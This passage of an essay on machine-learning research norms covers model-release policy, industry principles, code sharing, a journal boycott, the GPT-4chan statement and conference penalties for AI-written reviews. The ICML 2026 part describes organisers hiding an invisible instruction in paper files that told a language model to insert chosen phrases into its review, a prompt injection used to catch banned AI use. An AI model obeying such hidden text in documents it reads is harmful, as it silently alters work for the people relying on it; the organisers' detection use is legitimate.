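3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal, and the board makes a recommendation.
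4. The developer decides whether to follow the recommendation and gives successful applicants access.

They hoped that norms would emerge from a series of such decisions, much as the 2020 NeurIPS organisers had hoped that precedents would accumulate in ethics review. The developer would still make the final decision, but other people could see when it had overruled the board. A company that ignored good advice would then at least risk criticism, whereas it could ignore the Partnership's recommendations without that risk.

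The board would have had less influence over open developers, even though an open release can't be reversed. Companies that restrict access might welcome help in choosing which outside researchers receive it, but open developers let everyone download their weights, so they don't need a board to make that choice.

The proposal did not settle the disagreement. Two of the four researchers, Liang and Bommasani, later helped organise a workshop on the responsible release of open models. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues announced the workshop, they were still asking whether AI would be "open or closed", which they called perhaps the biggest debate in technology policy.

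### Principles that left release open

In June 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued joint principles. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets them out under headings on prohibiting misuse, reducing unintentional harm and working with others. Under the principles, companies should publish and enforce rules for users, test models for weaknesses and report what they learn about safety.

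The companies had developed the principles from their experience of selling access through an interface, but hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy". Some could be, since anyone can test a model and document its faults before publishing it. But the suggested ways to enforce the rules included approving applications, limiting how much each customer could use the model and watching for unusual activity. A developer can do none of this once people are running the model on their own computers.

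The principles were easy to support because they contain no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all supplied supportive statements, although Microsoft and Google gave outsiders much less access to their largest models than OpenAI did. None of the three promised to follow the principles.

Liang also sent a statement commending the companies for taking a first step, but he wanted more people from universities and civil society to take part and stressed "the legitimacy of the process". Lipton, Lowe and others had similarly complained in 2019 about how OpenAI had acted, even when they shared its concerns. OpenAI chose which replies to print, so the replies don't show how many researchers disliked the principles or had never heard of them.

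In 2023 the Partnership issued guidance on deploying foundation models. When a company restricts access to one of the most capable models, Partnership on AI (2024) recommends limited external releases alongside internal testing, and cooperation with governments, other laboratories and academics to identify new risks. It calls this gradual approach "an emerging and less-explored guardrail". OpenAI had completed the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, hoping to set an example for the field. The Partnership had discussed that example with researchers from the start, but years later it still did not regard the practice as established.

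### From GPT-3 to open weights

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and in August 2019 it predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would probably be "a key foundation of responsible publication". In June 2020 it began offering its next model, GPT-3, through an API instead of releasing it in stages. The API let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply. A staged release ends when the public can download the weights, but a company can keep a model behind an API indefinitely.

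Two years later OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. This is a good argument for keeping control, since a company that watches how people use its model can respond to dangers it failed to predict. OpenAI also found that basic safety research made its models more useful commercially. The interface also brought in money, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

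The motives are even harder to separate for GPT-4. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published a paper on the model's design and training. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it also withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, and how it had assembled the data and trained the model. It cited both competition and safety as reasons.

The safety argument has some force. Liang and colleagues had written that a sufficiently detailed paper could be as useful as the model itself to an organisation with enough money to rebuild it. But they added that most papers are not that detailed. The omissions also conflicted with the Partnership's first recommendation, which asked researchers to report how much computing they used, partly because this shows who else could afford to build a similar model. The figure is useful both to readers assessing the threat and to rivals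 planning their own models.

The Partnership on AI had wanted to prevent companies from adopting overly restrictive release policies in the name of responsibility when their real aim was to protect intellectual property. Outsiders could assess a company's claim to be acting responsibly if it explained which details were dangerous and why. OpenAI gave its same two reasons for everything it omitted, so readers could not tell which details it would have published if it had no competitors.

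Other developers continued to publish weights. In December 2023, Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* named Meta, Stability AI, Hugging Face, Mistral, Together AI and EleutherAI as frequent releasers of open models. This was a change for Meta, whose researchers had withheld both a language model and a poker program in 2019, when the company was called Facebook.

Open release on this scale limits what the other companies can achieve by holding back. If nine of the ten groups able to build a model withhold it, but the tenth releases its models as a matter of policy, the model will still become public. The nine protect the public by waiting only until the tenth catches up. That delay may still be valuable, as the GPT-2 delay was meant to be, but its length depends on how fast the open developer works, not on how many others agree to wait.

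### Restricted access in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. That November it released one new model in two versions, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

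OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size, so the public received weaker models first, while Anthropic separated its versions by safeguards and by user. Liang and colleagues had recommended a similar approach with three rings of access: trusted colleagues, people who apply and are approved, and the general public. They thought the middle ring was particularly important and wanted an outside board to advise on who belonged in it. Organisations that want Mythos instead apply to Anthropic, which sells the model.

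This arrangement answers one of the main objections from 2019, when EFF and Howard argued that withholding GPT-2 would handicap the people trying to defend against it. A security firm with access to Mythos can look for flaws in software before criminals find them. The arrangement is less useful to a university group that wants to study how the model works, because such research often requires the weights, which Anthropic withholds for both versions.

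In July 2026, Artzi's essay still made much the same objection about academic access as Anandkumar had in 2019, but without the ridicule that had greeted OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The essay shows that the objection had survived. But it was one researcher's view of open models in general, written four months before the November release, so it doesn't show how common the objection was or whether the ridicule had stopped.

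### Whether a firm's restraint reflects a norm

Companies had become more willing to withhold models and details since 2019. This could be read as evidence of a norm among researchers, because researchers help make their companies' decisions. Scientists lead some of these companies, and others sit on review panels or advise panel members. Skilled staff can also resign or threaten to, as some respondents to the 2019 survey said they would over work on autonomous weapons. If managers withhold a model because they expect their researchers to object, those researchers are enforcing a norm, even though outsiders see only a company policy.

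The Partnership on AI's account of why companies review research gives this argument limited support. It lists five benefits to the company: managing risks better, avoiding legal trouble and bad publicity, winning public trust, reassuring employees, and showing regulators that it has been diligent. Only reassuring employees depends on what researchers think, and the other four would appeal even to a company whose scientists had no interest in the subject. The Partnership also worried that review could hurt a company's hiring, since a talented young researcher might choose an employer with no review process because publishing everything is better for a career.

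Cooperation between rivals is a second reason to suspect that a norm existed. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 competed for the same customers, yet they published common principles, which other competitors praised. Enforcing rules on users turns away some paying customers, and a company has more reason to accept this loss if it expects its rivals to do the same.

But that expectation also has to affect what companies do. A group that follows a norm will tend to relax when its peers stop complying, as the Grover team did in September 2019 after others had released large models. After that, companies mostly kept to their own policies. OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind its interface even though other developers were releasing weights, and Meta released weights even though Google was publishing only papers. Neither the cautious companies nor the open ones seem to have based their choices on what the others did,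 which is how they would behave if each followed its own convictions or commercial interests.

Managers can also impose restraint on researchers who disagree with it. Those researchers might publish freely if they moved to a university, and we could not infer from their employer's policy what they expected of one another.

The evidence for a norm is stronger if we consider a smaller group. Bicchieri defines a norm as applying within a particular group and to a particular kind of situation. Companies that sell access to language models may have come to expect one another to publish and enforce rules against misuse, even though they have no such expectation about releasing weights. This could be tested by watching how the others respond when one company stops enforcing its rules to attract customers. If they criticised it and kept their own rules while losing business, they would be following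 a norm. The joint principles did not commit any company to do either.

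## Norms the same researchers did adopt or enforce

Only some of the groups able to build a model like GPT-2 withheld their models in 2019, and about two-thirds of accepted NeurIPS papers had no impact statement once the section became optional. Machine learning researchers may be unable to form binding norms because the field is too large and scattered, or they may form norms that suit them and neglect those that mainly protect other people. A failed initiative is weak evidence for either explanation when the rule was clumsy and the danger was uncertain, so it helps to look at how the same researchers treated other rules.

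Sharing code may benefit each author who does it, whereas careful reviewing benefits researchers as a group but takes time that each would rather spend on their own paper. If the field cannot form norms, we would expect it to fail at rules like one requiring careful reviewing, even though everyone gains from them.

### Sharing code

NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme in 2019, a year before it introduced impact statements. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the conference expected, but did not require, authors to supply code for accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm. Authors also had to complete a checklist on their methods, and volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 of the papers.

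| Conference | Policy on code | Submitted papers with code | Final versions with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Most authors from industry reported supplying code by the final deadline, although many had left it out of their first submission. They did so even though some researchers objected that their data were confidential or their software proprietary. Others pointed out that few people could afford to rerun the largest experiments, or that copying an author's code also copies its mistakes.

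Releasing code takes work and gives competitors a head start, but it also brings citations. Reviewers gave higher scores to papers submitted with code, perhaps because careful teams both write better papers and share more. NeurIPS had already accepted the papers by the final deadline, so authors who added code then were not doing it to get in. They may have wanted citations, or felt that colleagues expected it. In 3,881 responses to a survey, reviewers said they had wished for code when a paper lacked it.

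The figures have weaknesses. Reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have supplied code at submission, and ICML's 67% suggests that sharing was already increasing before the NeurIPS policy took full effect. Pineau and colleagues were also reporting on a programme that several of them had helped run.

Even so, about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, although this was optional, whereas only a third discussed social impact when NeurIPS made that voluntary in 2021. The rate of code sharing is evidence that the field can establish some common practices. It also fits the self-interest explanation well, but it is poor evidence of a binding norm because many researchers would have gained from sharing code whatever their colleagues did.

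### The pledge against a Nature journal

In 2018 researchers pledged not to submit to, review for or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers for access. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wrote the pledge. More than 2,500 people had signed it by 9 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018), and about 3,000 had signed a week later.

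The pledge resembled an earlier protest in 2001, when the editorial board of a subscription journal, *Machine Learning*, resigned together and founded a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Those editors gave up positions they already held, which is a greater sacrifice than promising to avoid a journal that did not yet exist.

Most signatories lost little by making the pledge, because they published at conferences whose papers were free to read and gave up only one possible outlet. A paper in a Nature journal can still be valuable to a researcher whose university or funder cares about famous names. Nobody enforced the pledge beyond making the signatures public, and there is no published count of how many signatories kept it.

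The journal opened in 2019 as planned, and in 2021 it introduced the ethics rule that the Partnership on AI counted as an endorsement of the Partnership's recommendations. The pledge did not stop the journal, but the signatories had objected specifically to its becoming an outlet of record for machine learning, and conferences kept that role. They would probably have kept it without the pledge, because the field's habits and careers already depended on them.

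A boycott, like an agreement to withhold models, can fail even if most researchers honour it. A journal that publishes a few hundred papers a year needs only a small minority of the field to write for it, and it can also recruit authors from neighbouring disciplines, so it can survive even if thousands of researchers refuse. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that signatories broke their word.

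Thousands of researchers quickly agreed to the public pledge, which suggests that the field can act collectively. The pledge also defended openness that benefited them. But free access also helps readers outside the field, including those whose libraries cannot afford subscriptions, so self-interest may not have been the only motive.

### The statement on GPT-4chan

In June 2022 researchers tried to punish a member of their own field, Yannic Kilcher, for what he had done with a language model. Kilcher, who made popular videos about machine learning and was chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge, had trained the model, GPT-4chan, on more than three million discussion threads from a section of the website 4chan notorious for racist and violent posts. He used it to publish over 30,000 posts there without revealing that a program had written them, and he made the model available for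 download on Hugging Face.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised an open statement that called Kilcher's conduct irresponsible and said he deserved censure. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. The signatories accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it. They mainly condemned Kilcher for deploying the bot among people who did not know what it was, so the statement is only indirect evidence of what they thought about publishing weights.

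The signatories included Sam Bowman and Delip Rao, who had both criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, and Miles Brundage, who had defended OpenAI's decision. They had disagreed about a model that might be misused, but they agreed about this one, which its maker had already misused. Artzi, who wrote in defence of open models in 2026, also signed.

Signing required almost no sacrifice or risk, however. No signatory had to give up a model or a paper, and Kilcher was not an employer or a powerful laboratory that could damage their careers. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called a condemnation of one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Researchers would have shown more commitment by making a similar statement about a company that funded their work. The statement also attracted about an eighth as many signatures as the journal pledge,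 although the field had grown in the meantime. That may reflect weaker support, less publicity or reluctance to name an individual.

Hugging Face had more power than the signatories because it hosted the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cut off access after more than 1,000 downloads, according to Fortune (2022). No one could control the copies already downloaded. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", and Kilcher replied by asking for a concrete example of harm.

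The episode is some evidence that researchers can share a standard even when it protects outsiders. But the signatories thought the field still lacked community norms for developing and deploying such models. They were trying to create one by condemning an easy case, so we can't infer whether they would follow it in a hard one.

### How much openness researchers want

Researchers' support for openness also depends on what would be made public. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 recent participants in machine learning conferences for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. More than 80% wanted conferences to publish the anonymous reviews of accepted papers and allow public comments on them. Only 27.1% wanted conferences to publish all rejected manuscripts.

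Authors have a practical reason for this distinction. They often resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, where reviewers may judge a paper more harshly if they can see it was rejected before. Of the authors who answered, 28.4% said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers, and more than half of those who explained why mentioned this bias against resubmissions.

Some respondents supported openness despite a personal risk, though others seem to have supported it only until it could harm them. About a third of reviewers feared that someone could identify them from a published review, yet only about 11% of respondents wanted all reviews kept private, so most of the worried reviewers must have favoured publishing at least some.

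The organisers of ICLR 2025 sent the survey to people involved in the conference, which publishes every submission and review. Researchers who dislike this practice may have avoided the conference, so support in the wider field could be lower. The respondents were also judging the openness of peer review, and someone can want reviews published but dangerous models withheld. The survey suggests that researchers treat openness as a default with exceptions, much as respondents did in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey on sharing code and models.

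### Penalties for careless reviewing and writing

Chatbots have made it easier for researchers to neglect their duty to review one another's work carefully. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the answer saves hours, but the paper's authors get a worse review. Conferences responded in 2025 and 2026 with penalties far harsher than any they had imposed for thin discussions of social harm.

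In 2025, CVPR let its program chairs reject the papers of any reviewer whom an area chair had flagged as "highly irresponsible". They rejected 19 papers on this basis, according to CSPaper's *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*, and some of the offending reviews were machine-written. EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, rejected 82 of 8,174 submissions (about 1%) that year for irresponsible reviewing. CSPaper called EMNLP's policy "novel and controversial". The organisers replied in *New Desk Rejection Practice for EMNLP 2025* that they had seriously considered letting the papers proceed, and that reviewers had been able to read about the consequences beforehand.

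In 2026, ICML offered two rules for AI in reviewing because its surveys had found researchers divided over it. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

The organisers then set a trap, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe:

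1. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's file, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to use both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match before ICML took action.

Any given pair of phrases had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked. The search found 795 machine-assisted reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. Of these people, 398 were reviewers whom authors had put forward in return for having their own work reviewed. ICML rejected these authors' 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, even if their co-authors had done nothing wrong.

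This was nearly fifty times the rate at which NeurIPS had rejected papers on ethical grounds in 2020, and it shows that a conference can impose painful penalties on its own members when its organizers want to. Reviewers are also tempted to avoid careful reviewing, which is the kind of temptation a norm has to overcome, so the case is evidence against the claim that the field's institutions cannot enforce anything.

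Hundreds of reviewers broke the ban, though they could have chosen the other rule. Their share of all reviewers under the ban is unknown, and the trap caught only careless users, because anyone who noticed the hidden instruction could remove it. Agarwal and colleagues report that some offenders wrote to accept responsibility, which suggests that they thought the rule legitimate. But accepting responsibility after a penalty is different from complying beforehand, and the organisers did not say how many wrote.

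ICML can also punish researchers for what their co-authors submit. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that if people submit low-quality machine-written papers or many slight variations on one idea, ICML can reject every paper by any of the authors involved. A senior researcher could lose papers over an abuse they knew nothing about, so heads of research groups have a reason to supervise their colleagues, which conference organisers could never do.

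The largest recorded breach was in NeurIPS 2026's small track for papers that argue a position. Authors had to write these papers substantially themselves and state how they had used AI. NeurIPS ran the submissions through AI-detection software, rejected 178 of them (18.4%), and requested evidence of compliance for another 123 (12.7%). The chairs had tested the software on older papers and chosen thresholds meant to avoid false accusations, but they conceded that borderline cases would remain. They also wrote that researchers disagreed substantially about what the rules should be, so some authors may have broken this rule because they never accepted it.

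### Interest or ease of proof

These penalties seem to support the self-interest explanation. Researchers suffer from bad reviews themselves, and conferences punish bad reviewers, while the people whom surveillance or disinformation would harm have no vote at NeurIPS. But breaches of reviewing rules are also easier to prove. A hidden phrase in a review is close to proof of a breach, whereas people can disagree about whether a computer vision paper will do more harm than good, and reviewers at NeurIPS seldom flagged the same papers.

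ICLR helps separate the two, because it treated two abuses differently although both burdened its members. In November 2025, it threatened to reject papers by reviewers who posted very poor machine-written reviews. Its later account of the 2026 conference describes a milder response. ICLR did not trust detectors enough to punish people on their evidence alone, so it told area chairs which reviews two detectors had both flagged as wholly machine-written. It also said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews.

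Invented references were easier to prove, because a cited work either exists or does not. At least three people checked each suspect paper, and ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, an unusually high rate that it attributed partly to invented references. In 2026, ACL, another natural language processing conference, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. It treated this as a clear violation whether a person or a program had made up the reference.

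The preprint server arXiv uses a similar standard. In May 2026 Dietterich, who now chairs its computer science section, announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, 404 Media reported. The server's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Part of the difference in severity is therefore due to how easily a violation can be proved, so the contrast with ethics review is weaker evidence of selfishness than it appears from the numbers.

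### The limit on preprints

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its volunteer moderators had been struggling with the volume of submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help. She described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

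Submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. The first month therefore gives no sign of a slowdown, though one month is too short to judge.

The total could have risen without researchers breaking the rule, because the limit applies to each submitter. The total can grow if more people submit, or if few of them had ever posted more than two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. That would follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose, and the totals cannot show how often it happened.

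Some researchers reject the limit's purpose too. Avasthi (2026) argued that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, and complained that even rejected submissions count towards it. arXiv also serves physics, mathematics and other fields, so its totals are a poor measure of machine learning. The case is evidence of what a repository can impose, but little evidence of what researchers expect of one another.

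### What withholding a model would require

| Rule | Cost of complying | Who enforced it | Recorded compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply code, NeurIPS 2019 | Extra work and help for competitors, offset by citations | Nobody | 74.4% of final versions |
| Boycott a journal, 2018 | One possible outlet | Nobody | About 3,000 signatures, but no count of kept promises |
| Do not deploy a bot like GPT-4chan, 2022 | Little for most researchers | 360 signatories, and Hugging Face as host | No general figure |
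| Review without AI, ICML 2026 | Several hours of work | Program chairs | At least 506 reviewers broke it |
| Write position papers without AI, NeurIPS 2026 | Days of work | Track chairs | 18.4% of papers rejected, with 12.7% in doubt |
| Post at most two preprints a month, 2026 | Delay for prolific submitters | arXiv | Not reported |
| Withhold models like GPT-2, 2019 | Credit, and a model others could build on | Nobody | Three of ten groups deferred fairly clearly |

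Comparing these rules with a norm of withholding is unfair, partly because code sharing is useful even when a quarter of authors refuse, whereas withholding a dangerous model fails if one group releases it. If ten groups each independently had a 74.4% chance of withholding the model, matching the code-sharing rate, the chance that none released it would be about 5%.

Researchers also gain readers by sharing code and lose them by withholding a model. The ICML organisers rejected 497 papers, but they had no comparable power over model weights that a group put online.

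None of these rules combined being burdensome to follow, easy to check and mainly beneficial to outsiders, so none can fully show whether researchers accepted them out of self-interest or because compliance was easy to prove. The nearest example is the 2021 NeurIPS paper whose authors agreed to replace a withdrawn dataset of tiny images. Anyone could verify which dataset they had used, and they had little to gain from the change beyond getting their paper accepted. But replacing a dataset, while inconvenient, is much easier to accept than giving up the model.
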